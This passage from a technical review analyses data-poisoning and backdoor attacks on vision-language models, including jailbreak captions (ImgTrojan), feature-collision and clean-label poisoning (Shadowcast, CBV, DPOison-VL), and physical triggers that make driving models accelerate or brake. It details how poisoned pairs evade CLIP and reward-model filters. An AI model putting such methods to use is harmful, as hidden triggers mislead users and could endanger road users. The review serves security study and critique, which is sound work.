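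A further test supports this explanation and suggests that the image is mostly a way of delivering the text. When the researchers typed the stronger text into the model they had poisoned with it, the ASR was 81.2%, close to the 83.5% they got through the image. For the weaker text, the ASR was 22.4% when typed and 28.1% through the image.

ImgTrojan reports a success rate of 83.5% for the image and 48.6% for the typed text, which had been expected to set an upper limit on the attack. The paper attributes the gap to interactions between vision and language, but a likelier explanation is that fine-tuning on the poisoned captions made the model more responsive to that particular text. The 48.6% was measured on the original model, and on the poisoned model the two methods perform almost equally.

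The attack was weaker on other models. With nine poisoned images and the stronger text, the ASR was 27.3% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, compared with 61.4% on the smaller version, although typing the same text into the unpoisoned 13-billion model worked 85.7% of the time. On Alibaba's Qwen-VL-Chat, 92 poisoned images gave an ASR of 23.1% with the text that had been stronger on LLaVA and 30.1% with the other, compared with 11.3% with no attack. The researchers had limited the Qwen test to requests on which the typed texts always succeeded, so the jailbreak lost most of its effect when delivered through images. They suspect this is because Qwen's chat format marks which speaker wrote each message, and the model may give less weight to an instruction in its own reply than to one from the user.

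Ordinary quality checks would not reveal the backdoor. The poisoned model described clean images about as well as the clean fine-tuned copy. It scored 44.6 on 1,000 sampled questions about pictures when poisoned with the stronger text and 92 images, against 43.9 for the copy. These tests measure how well the model understands images, so they don't show whether it still refuses harmful requests when the trigger is absent.

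### Getting past the data filter

Developers who collect captioned images from the web often use CLIP to score how well each image matches its text, then discard pairs that score below a threshold, commonly 0.3. A jailbreak text used alone as a caption is unrelated to its photograph, so the researchers appended the original caption to it before testing the filter. Of these poisoned pairs, 78.07% scored above 0.3.

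The filter misses them because it checks only whether the text fits the picture, not whether it is dangerous. The appended caption fits, and adding the jailbreak text in front lowered the similarity score by only 0.028 on average.

However, the version that got past the filter is much weaker. When the original caption followed the jailbreak text, the ASR fell from 83.5% to 17.1% for the stronger text and from 28.1% to 3.7% for the weaker one. When the caption came first, the ASR fell less, to 48.6% and 22.0%. The jailbreak text may work better immediately before the harmful request than with a long image description in between. The 83.5% success rate therefore comes from a different version of the attack, which would probably have done much worse against the filter.

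The researchers also tried filtering on the text itself, using a reward model, which is trained to score the quality of answers. Poisoned captions tended to score lower than clean ones, but the ranges overlapped. The lowest clean caption scored −2.55, while the highest poisoned one scored 1.54. To catch every poisoned caption, a developer would also have to discard every clean one that scored below 1.54.

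Imperfect detection matters more when one image may be enough. If a filter catches each poisoned example with probability 0.99 and an attacker plants 100, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63.4\%$$

The researchers say that filtering with a safety-trained model takes more computation than the similarity check, and their threat model assumes that developers will skip thorough filtering to save computation. That assumption looks weak for a dataset of this size. The 9,198 captions average 230 tokens each, or about 2.1 million tokens in total. Reading them once takes far less computation than the fine-tuning, which goes through each caption four times per pass and also updates the weights. The assumption is more plausible for web collections with billions of pairs.

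An easier check is to search the training captions for repeated passages. This would expose the 92-image attack, in which the same long text appears under 92 different photographs. The researchers chose image delivery because simple rule-based filters can block typed jailbreak prompts, but a developer could also run those filters over the training captions. They would catch even a single copy of a prompt from a public website, but not a new prompt that an attacker had written.

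### What later work has added

Later papers have cited ImgTrojan more often than they have replicated it. The survey *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs* (2026) describes the attack as stealthy and able to survive fine-tuning on clean data, but in the original experiment this fine-tuning cut the stronger text's attack success rate from 83.5% to 20.3%.

*BackdoorVLM* comes closest to re-testing ImgTrojan, using a simplified version of the attack. It ties a single trigger image directly to compliant answers to harmful requests, with no jailbreak text and no second turn. With 200 such examples, about 1% of the training set, the ASR was 99.7% on LLaVA-1.5 and 100.0% on the newer Qwen2.5-VL, and 0.0% on both without the trigger image. *BackdoorVLM* scores answers only by how they open, so these figures are not comparable with ImgTrojan's. The results suggest that a whole image is a reliable trigger on a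 newer model, but *BackdoorVLM* did not test whether jailbreak text hidden in a caption still works there.

The rates without the trigger are zero because the benchmark's training data also includes harmful requests without the trigger, paired with refusals, which teach the model to refuse unless the trigger is present. An attacker could add these examples openly, since they look like ordinary safety data. The compliant examples are much harder to hide than ImgTrojan's captions because they contain harmful requests and answers to them. A whole-image trigger also needs less poisoned data than a small patch. The noise patch barely affected LLaVA-1.5's compliance at a poison rate of 1% but reached an ASR of 99.7% at 5%.

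Poisoned answers may not need to contain harmful text. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) tested text-only models, adding a trigger word to a small number of training prompts and pairing them with the one-word answer "Sure". After this training, some of the models, but not all, answered unseen harmful requests that contained the trigger while still refusing the same requests without it. A filter that searches training answers for harmful content would find nothing in these answers. The study did not test images as triggers.

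The poison may not need to include images either. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Skin*, start from a model with a backdoor that responds to a typed trigger word, and then build an image that activates it. Their method uses the fact that the backbone handles projected image features like extra words. If $e_\tau$ is the vector for the trigger word, the attacker looks for a small change $\delta$ to an image $I$ such that one of the vectors in

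$$W \cdot g(I + \delta)$$

comes close to $e_\tau$. The backbone then reacts much as if the user had typed the word. Wang and colleagues tested this on several recent open models, including Qwen2.5-VL and Gemma-3, with jailbreaking among the planted behaviours. A developer could therefore check every training image and still end up with a backdoor that an image can activate, if the text data or the language backbone was already compromised.

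For the 4-billion-parameter Gemma-3, they report that the image raised the ASR by up to 330%. That is a relative increase, so the typed trigger can't have worked more than about 23% of the time in that case. The attacker also needs the model's weights and the original trigger word, whereas ImgTrojan's attacker only needs to get a caption into the training data and keep a copy of the photograph.

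## Correctly captioned images that change what a model says: Shadowcast and later clean-label attacks

Shadowcast, which Xu and colleagues published a month before ImgTrojan, poisons training data with correctly captioned photographs that have very small changes to their pixels. Unlike ImgTrojan's poisoned captions, these examples have nothing visibly wrong with them. A model fine-tuned on them gives wrong answers about a chosen subject to anyone who asks.

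### How a true caption can teach something false

The attacker picks an original concept, A, and a destination concept, B, and wants the model to mistake A for B. If A is junk food and B is healthy food, the poisoned examples contain pictures of salads but none of burgers.

To make one example, the attacker takes a photograph of a salad and has a vision-language model describe it. The description may list the vegetables without mentioning health, so the attacker has a language model rewrite it to stress how nutritious the meal is. The text still fits the photograph. The attacker then takes a photograph of a burger and adjusts the salad's pixels until the vision encoder gives both pictures nearly the same features. If $x_d$ is the salad, $x_o$ the burger and $F$ the encoder, the poisoned image $x_p$ solves

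$$\min_{x_p}\ \|F(x_p)-F(x_o)\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|x_p-x_d\|_\infty \le \epsilon$$

The attacker minimises the distance between the two feature vectors without changing any pixel value by more than $\epsilon$. Xu and colleagues set $\epsilon$ to 8/255, or eight steps on the usual 0 to 255 scale for each red, green or blue value. This technique, known as feature collision, comes from earlier attacks on image classifiers.

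During fine-tuning, the frozen encoder turns the altered salad image into burger-like features, and the trainable part of the model learns to produce text about healthy food from such features. When a user later photographs a real burger, the encoder produces similar features, so the model gives the same kind of answer.

A toy encoder that outputs only two numbers, burger-likeness and salad-likeness, shows the arithmetic. An ordinary burger has features $(1, 0)$ and an ordinary salad $(0, 1)$. The model calls a dish with features $h$ healthy with probability

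$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-w\cdot h}}$$

and its weights start at $w = (-3, 3)$. It therefore calls the salad healthy 95% of the time and the burger 5% of the time.

Tiny pixel changes can move the features a long way because their effects add up across many pixels. Say burger-likeness is a weighted sum of 100,000 pixel values between 0 and 1, each with a weight of 0.0003 or −0.0003. If the attacker shifts every value by 8/255 in whichever direction raises the sum, burger-likeness goes up by $100{,}000 \times 0.0003 \times 8/255 \approx 0.94$. Suppose the attacker lowers salad-likeness in a similar way, and the altered salad image ends up at $(0.9, 0.1)$.

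Now train on the true statement that the salad is healthy. With a learning rate of 1, each step adds $(1-p)\,h$ to the weights.

- For an unaltered salad, $p$ is already 0.95, so the step adds about $(0, 0.05)$ and leaves the burger's score alone.
- For the altered salad, $p$ is only 0.08, so the step adds about $(0.83, 0.09)$, and nearly all of the change falls on the burger weight.

After five steps on the altered salad, the weights are about $(0.19, 3.35)$. The model now calls an untouched burger healthy 55% of the time, and its answers about salads are slightly better than before.

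Correctly described burgers in the clean data would lower the burger weight again, so the attack should work best on subjects that rarely appear in the clean data. Xu and colleagues' clean data consisted of general image descriptions, which probably included few dashboard warning lights. They did not test how many correct examples of A would cancel the poison.

### Four subjects and up to 200 poisoned pictures

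Xu and colleagues tried two swaps of labels and two misleading narratives.

| What the user's photograph shows (A) | What the model should see (B) | Test question |
|---|---|---|
| Donald Trump | Joe Biden | Who is this person? |
| A check-engine light | A low-fuel light | What does this warning light mean? |
| A burger and fries | Healthy, nutritious food | Is the food in the image healthy? |
| Children playing video games | An activity good for physical health | Is this activity good for physical health? |

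Shadowcast collected images of each concept from Google's image search and sorted them by hand. It used about 200 per concept to make the poison and another 200 of each original concept for testing. It then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 for one pass over 3,500 clean image-description pairs plus between five and 200 poisoned pairs. Making a poisoned image took 86 seconds on average on a single workstation graphics card, so an attacker could make 50 in a little over an hour.

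For the label swaps, an answer counted as a success only if it named B and not A. With 30 poisoned pairs, equal to 0.9% of the clean set, the attack success rate was above 60%. With more than 50, it was above 95% for Trump and above 80% for the warning light. Rewording the test questions made little difference.

The poisoned models scored about the same as a clean fine-tuned model on the benchmarks VizWiz, which uses questions blind people asked about their own photographs, and GQA, which tests reasoning about objects and their relations. These scores are weak evidence of whether a developer would catch the attack, because few general-purpose questions concern the one subject the attacker chose.

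Searching the training data may work better. Even if a hundred captions that all dwell on nutrition are each true, together they form a pattern. In *TraceGuard*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) search a whole dataset for such patterns. They report removing an average of 98.4% of poisoned examples across 19 attack set-ups, along with 5.4% of the clean ones.

### Did the persuasion attacks persuade anyone?

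Xu and colleagues call the junk-food and video-game tasks persuasion attacks and write that the answers subtly shift users' perceptions, but they did not measure any such shift. GPT-3.5 Turbo classified each answer by whether it described the food or activity as healthy. Its labels matched those of human judges 99% of the time, so the attack success rate is a reliable measure of the model's answers.

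In the video-game task, LLaVA-1.5 fine-tuned only on clean data already described the games as good for physical health for about half of the test images. Xu and colleagues interpret this as a neutral starting view. This baseline also means the poison can account for at most about 50 percentage points of any success rate on this task.

In the human study, eleven participants completed 18 surveys of 30 answers each, rating the answers from 1 to 5 for coherence and for relevance to the image. They rated coherence from the text alone, without looking at the picture. The instructions told them to ignore whether an answer was factually correct about the target concept, so a well-argued claim that junk food is healthy could earn full marks. The survey's title told them that they were evaluating poisoned models. Participants found the poisoned models' answers coherent and mostly relevant to the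 images, with a small drop in relevance on the junk-food task. They did not report what they believed about burgers before or after reading.

That drop in relevance may matter more than its size suggests. In one published example, the clean model looks at a hamburger and fries and explains why they are unhealthy. The poisoned model replies that the meal is healthy and contains fresh vegetables, including broccoli. The training has taught the model to associate burger features with descriptions of salads, so it misdescribes the meal as well as misjudging it. The person who took the photograph can see that there is no broccoli. One of the video-game answers is harder to dismiss because it says that games can improve hand-eye coordination and reflexes, which nothing in the photograph contradicts.

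In *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) measured how text alone changes belief. Each of 1,192 participants rated how true 20 news headlines or 20 trivia statements were, saw an AI verdict on each, and could then revise the rating. Some saw only "true" or "false", while others also saw an explanation. Half of the verdicts were deceptive. False explanations raised belief in false headlines more than a bare false verdict did, and they were more persuasive than honest explanations. Explanations were less convincing when their reasoning did not support the verdict.

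GPT-3 wrote the explanations and the researchers kept only good ones, so the experiment shows what well-made deceptive text can do, while a poisoned assistant's answers are not selected for quality. Ordinary AI answers can also change people's beliefs. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants' agreement with the AI on opinion questions rose from 50.0% to 65.2% after they read its answer, although in 22.1% of all cases people did not change their belief.

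Shadowcast's persuasion attack could probably change some people's minds, especially when the photograph doesn't settle the question. People have little to check an explanation of a headline against, whereas they can see a burger for themselves. Xu and colleagues did not run an experiment that showed people their own photographs alongside a poisoned model's answers, which would give a better estimate of the effect.

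### Unfamiliar models, cropped images and compression

Feature collision works best when the attacker has the same encoder as the victim. Xu and colleagues also made poisoned images with InstructBLIP and MiniGPT-v2, whose encoders differ from LLaVA-1.5's, and then fine-tuned LLaVA-1.5 on them. The attack was weaker overall but still worked. Its success generally rose with the amount of poison, though not consistently on the junk-food task with images made using MiniGPT-v2. Poison made with LLaVA-1.5 was also less effective on MiniGPT-v2 than poison made with MiniGPT-v2.

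All four of Shadowcast's attack tasks still worked when Xu and colleagues randomly resized and cropped the training images, a common step that could have disrupted the attacker's pixel changes. The attacks worked better when the attacker had allowed for this step while making the images. JPEG compression did more damage, but three of the four tasks still worked. Simulating the compression while making the poisoned images improved the results in most cases.

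Shadowcast performed worse in an independent test. In *CBV*, Guo, Qin and colleagues (2026) compared it with their own attack on four models. With 5% of the data poisoned, Shadowcast's success rates were 56% to 58% on captioning and 63% to 66% on question answering. Xu and colleagues had exceeded 60% with less than 1% poisoned.

Differences between the two tests probably explain much of the gap. Guo and colleagues' task was to turn people into dogs, and their clean data came from COCO and a question-answering set, both full of correctly described people. Their task also uses a trigger, which Shadowcast does not have, and they don't explain how they adapted Shadowcast to use one. They also set the "perturbation rate" to 0.1 for all the comparison attacks. If this is the same quantity as $\epsilon$, it is about three times the limit in the original Shadowcast experiment, which would explain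 why the Shadowcast images in their illustrations look noisy.

### Hiding a trigger in correctly captioned images: CBV

Guo and colleagues dispute that Shadowcast is clean-label, because its attacker writes new text for each image. Shadowcast still meets the more common test, which is whether the images and captions match to a human reader. But the distinction matters in practice, because CBV's attacker can alter some of the images in an existing dataset and publish it with every caption unchanged. A developer who compared the captions with the originals would find no difference.

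This attacker can only supply data and knows nothing about the model that others will train on it. The attacker wants to plant a backdoor that makes the model describe people as dogs whenever the trigger is in the picture. The trigger is a faint pattern that can be added to any image. The attacker makes it once, by searching for a change that weakens the match between photographs and their captions in CLIP, then adds it to a picture and uses the result as a guide for making the poisoned images.

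CBV adds the trigger's features to a clean image by redrawing part of it with a diffusion model, which generates images by starting from noise and removing it step by step. At each step, the attacker steers the picture towards the features that CLIP assigns to the triggered picture and its description. Only the region that matters most to an image classifier changes. The poisoned images are presumably photographs of dogs with their true captions, since the backdoor needs text about dogs. Fine-tuning then teaches the model to associate the features of triggered pictures with the word "dog", much as Shadowcast associates burger features with healthy food.

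With 5% of the data poisoned, CBV had an attack success rate (ASR) between 83.6% and 87.7% on LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-v2, Qwen2.5-VL and InstructBLIP, for both captioning and question answering. Five clean-label attacks designed for image or video classifiers reached between 5% and 15% in the same tests. Most of CBV's strength seems to come from how it makes the images. With an ordinary patch as the trigger, it still reached 78.4% on COCO captions, compared with 84.3% for the optimised pattern. Without guidance from the triggered picture's text, its ASR on LLaVA-1.5 fell from 85.8% to 74.5%.

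Guo and colleagues count an answer as a success if it contains the word "dog", so a photograph of a person walking a dog could count without any attack. They don't give the success rate for an unpoisoned model, but it can't be very high, because some failed attacks scored as low as 5.4%. They also leave out the false activation rate. On LLaVA-1.5, the CIDEr caption score fell from 131.2 to 121.1 and question-answering accuracy from 78.2% to 74.9%. They describe the loss of normal performance as almost nothing, but a developer with a clean version to compare might well notice losses of that size.

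The poison rate is also high for an attacker who has to place the images in somebody else's dataset. ASR on LLaVA-1.5 was about 60% with 2% of the data poisoned and approached 80% at 4%. The rate is less of an obstacle for an attacker who publishes the whole dataset, as in CBV's threat model.

CBV's images differ more from the originals than a strict pixel limit would allow. They scored 0.71 on SSIM, a measure of structural similarity on which identical images score 1. Guo and colleagues argue that a poisoned image needs to look natural rather than stay close to the original, because a reviewer will not usually have the original. The argument is fair, but they support their claim of naturalness only with example pictures and automatic scores, and did not ask people to pick out the poisoned images.

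### Correct preferences that teach the wrong answer: DPOison-VL

Developers often train an assistant further after instruction tuning, by showing it pairs of answers and marking the better one. A common method is direct preference optimisation (DPO). For an image $I$ and question $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it computes the margin

$$m = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid I,x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^-\mid I,x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid I,x)}$$

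where $\pi_\theta$ is the probability under the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the probability under a frozen copy of the starting model. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$, where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the toy example and $\beta$ is a scaling constant. Training therefore makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one.

*DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026) poisons preference training using only correct preferences, which a reviewer would accept. A poisoned example might show Joe Biden and ask who he is, with "Joe Biden" as the preferred answer and "Donald Trump" as the rejected one. After training, the model also identifies Trump as Biden.

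The attacker can add preference pairs but can't change the other data or the training. Unlike Shadowcast's attacker, who needs only the encoder, this one needs all the weights of the starting model, which are public for open models. With them, the attacker can calculate what a training step on each poisoned pair would do. Let $T$ be how strongly the model prefers the correct answer to the attacker's answer on photographs of Trump, averaged over a set of them. If $g_t$ is the gradient of $T$ (the direction in which changing the weights raises $T$ fastest), and $g_c$ and $g_p$ are the gradients of the loss on the clean and the poisoned pairs, one training step with learning rate $\eta$ gives

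$$T(\theta') \approx T(\theta_0) - \eta\,\langle g_t,\; g_c + g_p\rangle$$

To push $T$ below zero, the attacker alters the Biden photographs' pixels, again by at most 8/255 each, until $g_p$ points in nearly the same direction as $g_t$. They then use the pairs that should lower $T$ the most.

Jian and Yang tested this with three swaps on Qwen3-VL-2B, the smallest of their Qwen models. The clean data had 12,283 preference pairs. The Trump and traffic-light tests used poisoned pairs equal to 2% of that number, about 246, and the car test used 5%, about 614.

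| Training data | Trump called Biden | Red car called blue | Red traffic light called green |
|---|---|---|---|
| No altered images | 0.0% | 0.5% | 1.0% |
| Images with random noise | 2.5% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Feature collision | 12.5% | 1.8% | 2.2% |
| DPOison-VL, pairs picked at random | 74.2% | 59.5% | 91.8% |
| DPOison-VL, best pairs | 79.8% | 66.5% | 98.0% |
| Openly wrong preferences | 83.8% | 64.0% | 98.5% |

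Nearly all of the attack's effect comes from the altered pixels, and picking the best pairs adds 6 to 7 points. The attack is about as effective as swapping the preferred and rejected answers on photographs of the target, a change a reviewer could catch. The models still answered correctly about Biden, blue cars and green lights, and their scores on VizWiz and GQA barely changed.

Shadowcast's poor result in the feature-collision row comes from preference training, a different kind of training from its own. Jian and Yang suggest that matching the encoder's features is too coarse for preference training, where the model has to distinguish between two complete answers. The age of the model is a less likely cause, because Guo and colleagues measured 57% to 65% for Shadowcast on Qwen2.5-VL, an earlier model in the same family, when they trained on ordinary captions and answers. A fair test would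 run feature collision on the same model under both kinds of training.

DPOison-VL can also make models describe junk food as healthy, as Shadowcast did. At a 2% poisoning rate, the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL called junk food healthy on 97.0% of test images, the 8-billion version on 87.0%, and InternVL3.5-8B, a model from another family, on 48.5%. Raising the poisoning rate to 5% increased InternVL's figure to 73.5%. As with Shadowcast, these figures measure what the model said, and Jian and Yang did not measure its effect on readers.

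They also derive a condition that guarantees success, under standard assumptions about how smoothly the loss changes. Let $\bar\psi_p$ be the average push that a poisoned pair gives towards the wrong answer, $\bar\psi_c$ the average push from a clean pair, and $\kappa$ the push needed to reverse the preference in a given number of steps. If $\bar\psi_p > \kappa > \bar\psi_c$, the preference reverses whenever the number of poisoned pairs per clean pair, $\rho$, satisfies

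$$\rho > \frac{\kappa - \bar\psi_c}{\bar\psi_p - \kappa}$$

With made-up values of $\kappa = 1$, $\bar\psi_c = 0$ and $\bar\psi_p = 40$, the attacker needs $\rho$ above 1/39, or about 2.6%. In this analysis, the attack's success depends on the poison rate rather than the number of poisoned pairs, but the analysis assumes that every step averages over the whole dataset and that the number of steps is fixed. A developer with ten times as much data usually takes ten times as many steps, so we can't tell from the formula whether a fixed number of poisoned pairs would stop working in a larger dataset.

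The attack is much weaker when the poison is made on a different model from the one being trained. Jian and Yang made poisoned pairs on the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL and trained three other models on them. The attack succeeded 12.5% to 20.5% of the time for the Trump and car swaps and 41.0% to 59.0% for the traffic light. The same pairs with unaltered images gave at most 0.5%, so the effect of the pixel changes carries over, but weakly. Even the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL called Trump Biden only 16.0% of the time. An attacker could make up some of the loss with more poison, though Jian and Yang did not report how much it would take.

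Processing the images before training gave mixed protection. After random cropping and resizing, the Trump swap still had a success rate of about 90% with 3% poison, and the traffic-light swap had a similar rate with 4%. JPEG compression barely hindered the Trump swap, but the traffic-light swap needed more poison to succeed. The car-colour swap's success rate stayed low after compression, even with 8% poison, the largest amount tested.

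## Everyday objects as triggers in driving models: BadVLMDriver

A driving model gets its images from the car's cameras, so an attacker who can't alter those images needs a trigger that is a physical object in the cameras' view. *Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Learning Systems in the Physical World* (2020) tested seven common objects as triggers for ordinary classifiers. *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models* (Ni, Ye and colleagues, 2024) introduced BadVLMDriver, a backdoor that makes a vision-language model tell the car to accelerate suddenly when a person with a red balloon comes into view.

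BadVLMDriver assumes a driving system that gives a vision-language model a camera image and asks it for a safe action. The model answers in words, for instance that the car should slow down, and a much faster conventional planner turns that decision into control signals. The attacker is a third-party firm that supplies the model, with full access to its weights and control of its training. The attack therefore doesn't show what someone could achieve by only slipping examples into a carmaker's dataset.

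### How the object becomes a trigger

Ni and colleagues used an image-editing model to add trigger objects such as balloons to existing road scenes, because photographing them on thousands of streets would take too long. They asked the unpoisoned vision-language model for the safe action in each edited scene, and had a separate language model replace that action with the attacker's. In one example, the original answer is to stop for a football in the road because it is a hazard. The rewritten answer is to accelerate suddenly, but it keeps the original reasoning that the action will prevent accidents. A person would notice the contradiction, but a planner that extracts only the action would not detect it.

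Each poisoned example has a clean counterpart, which pairs the unedited road scene with the unpoisoned model's answer to it. The loss is again a weighted sum over these clean examples and the poisoned ones, and the attacker chooses $\alpha$, the share of the weight on the poisoned examples.

The twin helps the model link the changed answer to the trigger object rather than to something else in the scene. If the poisoned scenes happened to include more night driving than the clean ones, the model could lower its loss by linking darkness with acceleration. With twins, every night scene appears once with each answer, so darkness does not help predict the answer. The object is the main difference within a pair, though the image editor may also leave traces that the model could learn.

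When Ni and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 on poisoned examples alone, the balloon backdoor for sudden acceleration had a false activation rate of 99.9%. Adding the clean twins lowered this to 0.3%. Because the first run had no clean examples, the comparison shows that the attack needs clean examples but not that they have to be twins. Training with 3,000 unrelated clean scenes instead would have tested that. Rewriting each answer also mattered, since using a fixed sentence instead raised the false activation rate to 37.6%.

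The attack worked best with $\alpha$ between 1/6 and 2/3. Even at 1/6, the poison gets about 17% of the weight, far more than the 0.5% poison rate in VL-Trojan's main experiment.

### Two models, five objects and two actions

Ni and colleagues poisoned LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4 using five trigger objects and two target actions, sudden braking and sudden acceleration. They made one poisoned and one clean training example from each of 3,000 front-camera frames in nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings. To measure the ASR, they digitally added the trigger object to 1,000 other nuScenes frames. They measured false activations on the same frames without the edits. Each cell below gives the ASR, then the false activation rate.

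| Model and action | Traffic cone | Balloon | Football | Rose | Fire hydrant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, brake | 89.3% / 3.7% | 80.4% / 0.3% | 70.5% / 1.1% | 67.6% / 1.9% | 65.3% / 0.9% |
| LLaVA-1.5, accelerate | 87.6% / 1.6% | 89.5% / 1.1% | 65.2% / 0.5% | 70.1% / 1.8% | 57.8% / 2.1% |
| MiniGPT-4, brake | 74.2% / 2.4% | 71.0% / 2.9% | 67.4% / 3.5% | 57.1% / 2.6% | 65.2% / 2.3% |
| MiniGPT-4, accelerate | 66.8% / 0.0% | 78.7% / 0.0% | 66.4% / 0.2% | 60.7% / 0.3% | 64.7% / 0.0% |

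The attack success rate averages 74% on LLaVA-1.5 and 67% on MiniGPT-4. Ni and colleagues suggest that LLaVA-1.5 learns the backdoor better because its language backbone is trainable, while MiniGPT-4's is frozen. The traffic cone's 3.7% false activation rate may be partly an artefact, because nuScenes frames sometimes contain real cones. The researchers took five of their cone photographs from the nuScenes test set.

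Ni and colleagues tested the attack on 100 real photographs of people holding balloons, some their own and some from the internet. The poisoned LLaVA-1.5 recommended sudden acceleration for 92% of them. The balloons in its training images had all been added digitally, so it must have learned something about balloons and not just traces of the editing. On 25 photographs each of cones and footballs, the rates ranged from 65% to 92%. The attack was more likely to fail in cluttered scenes, such as one full of bicycles.

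The paper reports a false activation rate of 0.3% alongside this 92%, but the two figures come from different images. The 0.3% was measured on nuScenes frames, which differ from the balloon photographs in camera, distance and setting, as well as in having no balloon. The paper lacks a control set of similar photographs of people without balloons. It also reports two false activation rates for the same combination of model, object and action, 0.3% in the test of the twins and 1.1% in the main results.

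Ni and colleagues don't report how often an unpoisoned model recommends sudden acceleration or braking. That probably matters little for acceleration, but a football in the road is a good reason to brake, so some of the braking recommendations counted as successes might have occurred without the poisoning.

Every BadVLMDriver test gave the model one still image and scored its text output. The tests did not use a moving vehicle or a closed-loop simulator, in which the model's decisions would change what the camera sees next. They also left out the planner, and a planner with its own collision checks might block acceleration towards a pedestrian.

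### What 0.3% means on the road

A false activation rate of 0.3% sounds negligible, but a driving model makes decisions all the time. At one decision a second, it makes 3,600 an hour, and

$$3{,}600 \times 0.003 \approx 11$$

of them would be false activations. At 1.1%, there would be about 40. The estimate is rough, because 0.3% of 1,000 images is three images. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.06% to 0.9%, or from 2 to 31 false activations an hour.

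Benchmarks would not reveal the problem. LLaVA-1.5 scored 79.83 on the VQAv2 question-answering benchmark before the attack and at least 79.55 after it, and three odd answers in 1,000 images could be mistaken for ordinary errors. A test drive should be more likely to reveal it. If false activations were independent, the chance of a one-hour drive without any would be only about 1 in 50,000. A developer would reject a model that kept calling for sudden acceleration, even without suspecting a backdoor.

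However, errors on successive frames are not independent. A red sign that causes a false activation stays in view for several seconds and can cause one in every frame. Suppose each false activation lasted for 20 consecutive decisions. The average would still be 11 an hour, but they would come in one burst about every two hours, and 58% of one-hour drives would have none. The test images are not independent either. nuScenes consists of short drives with about 40 annotated frames each, so the three false activations could all come from one drive.

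A common safeguard, having the planner act only when three decisions in a row agree, could make the backdoor harder to notice. If false activations are independent and occur on 0.3% of decisions, three in a row would happen about once in 10,000 hours. A balloon that triggers the model 92% of the time would still trigger all three decisions 78% of the time. The filter would hide isolated errors that might have warned the developer, but it would be much less effective against errors that come in bursts.

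The rate also depends on what is on the road, and a later attack shows how much look-alikes can matter. *BadDreamer* (Shuai, Xie and Zeng, 2026) poisons a world model, a network that predicts the next frames of a driving video and passes its internal prediction to the module that plans the car's path. In the poisoned clips, a delivery rider in a yellow helmet appears in the four frames given to the model but not in the four it has to predict. The model learns that such a rider disappears, and the planning module, which was trained only on clean data, then plans as if the road were empty.

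With 5% of clips poisoned, the model missed the rider and planned a path straight ahead in 86.2% of triggered clips, compared with 12.5% for a model fine-tuned on clean clips. A rider in blue caused the same failure in 24.6% of clips, and a yellow bicycle did so in 31.4%. Shuai and colleagues inserted the rider digitally and did not run a closed-loop test.

Ni and colleagues did not test look-alikes, such as red umbrellas or orange balls, so the false activation rate in a busy street could be well above 0.3%. However, an attacker can train a model to ignore inputs that only resemble the trigger. *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents* (2025) uses the paths of other vehicles as the trigger for a driving agent, and adds "negative training" so that the backdoor responds only to the exact paths.

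Someone carrying a red balloon could also set off the backdoor by accident, just as a user could set off BadSem's with a mismatched question. Traffic cones are so common that a developer would probably find a backdoor triggered by them within days of road testing.

### Graffiti and a translated question: GLA

*Multimodal Backdoor Attack on VLMs for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) presents GLA, an attack that combines a visual trigger with a language trigger. GLA uses an image generator to paint graffiti onto walls in the camera images and translates the user's question from English into another language, such as Chinese. The poisoned model outputs the attacker's text when it receives both the graffiti and the translated question. The attack trains only LoRA weights.

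The target, which the paper calls DriveVLM, is a lightweight question-answering model, not the driving system of the same name that Ni and colleagues cite. Its language backbone has 235 million parameters in the smaller version and 769 million in the larger.

The abstract reports a 90% success rate and no false activations at a 10% poison rate. In the results, 90% is the larger model's average over three poison rates, and its ASR at 10% was 100%. Wang and colleagues also trained models with only one half of the trigger:

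| Trigger | Smaller model, ASR at 2.5%, 5% and 10% poison | Larger model, ASR at 2.5%, 5% and 10% poison |
|---|---|---|
| Graffiti and translated question | 75%, 85%, 100% | 75%, 95%, 100% |
| Translated question only | 60%, 95%, 100% | 95%, 90%, 100% |
| Graffiti only | 10%, 15%, 65% | 5%, 10%, 20% |

The translated question accounts for nearly all of the attack's success. On the larger model it averaged 95% alone, which is better than the full trigger. Graffiti alone averaged 11.7%, probably because the frozen CLIP encoder gives a painted wall much the same features as a plain one. GLA is therefore weak evidence that graffiti could hijack a driving model. The attack also needs someone to ask the question in the right language, which would never happen in a driving system that always uses the same built-in question.

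Wang and colleagues say the model responds only when both halves of the trigger are present, and that the graffiti prevents false alarms. But they measured false activations only on ordinary inputs, so their results don't show how often the model trained on the full trigger responds to a translated question with no graffiti in view. If it usually does, any Chinese-speaking passenger could activate the backdoor.

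The test also looks very small. Every success rate is a multiple of five percentage points, which would fit 20 triggered inputs. The smaller model's false activation rates match whole numbers out of 195, 190 and 180, which would fit a test set of 200 examples. If so, the 100% success rate means 20 out of 20, and the true rate could be as low as 83%. Zero false activations in 180 inputs would be consistent with a true rate of up to about 1.7%, or about 60 false activations an hour at one decision a second.

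Wang and colleagues also claim that the attack improves the model's performance on clean inputs. The larger model's BLEU-1 score, which counts words shared with a reference answer, rose from 57.07 to an average of 63.56. But its CIDEr score fell from 3.10 to 3.00, and some of the older attacks they tested also raised BLEU-1, so the gain may not come from the graffiti.

### Tests with real objects and moving vehicles

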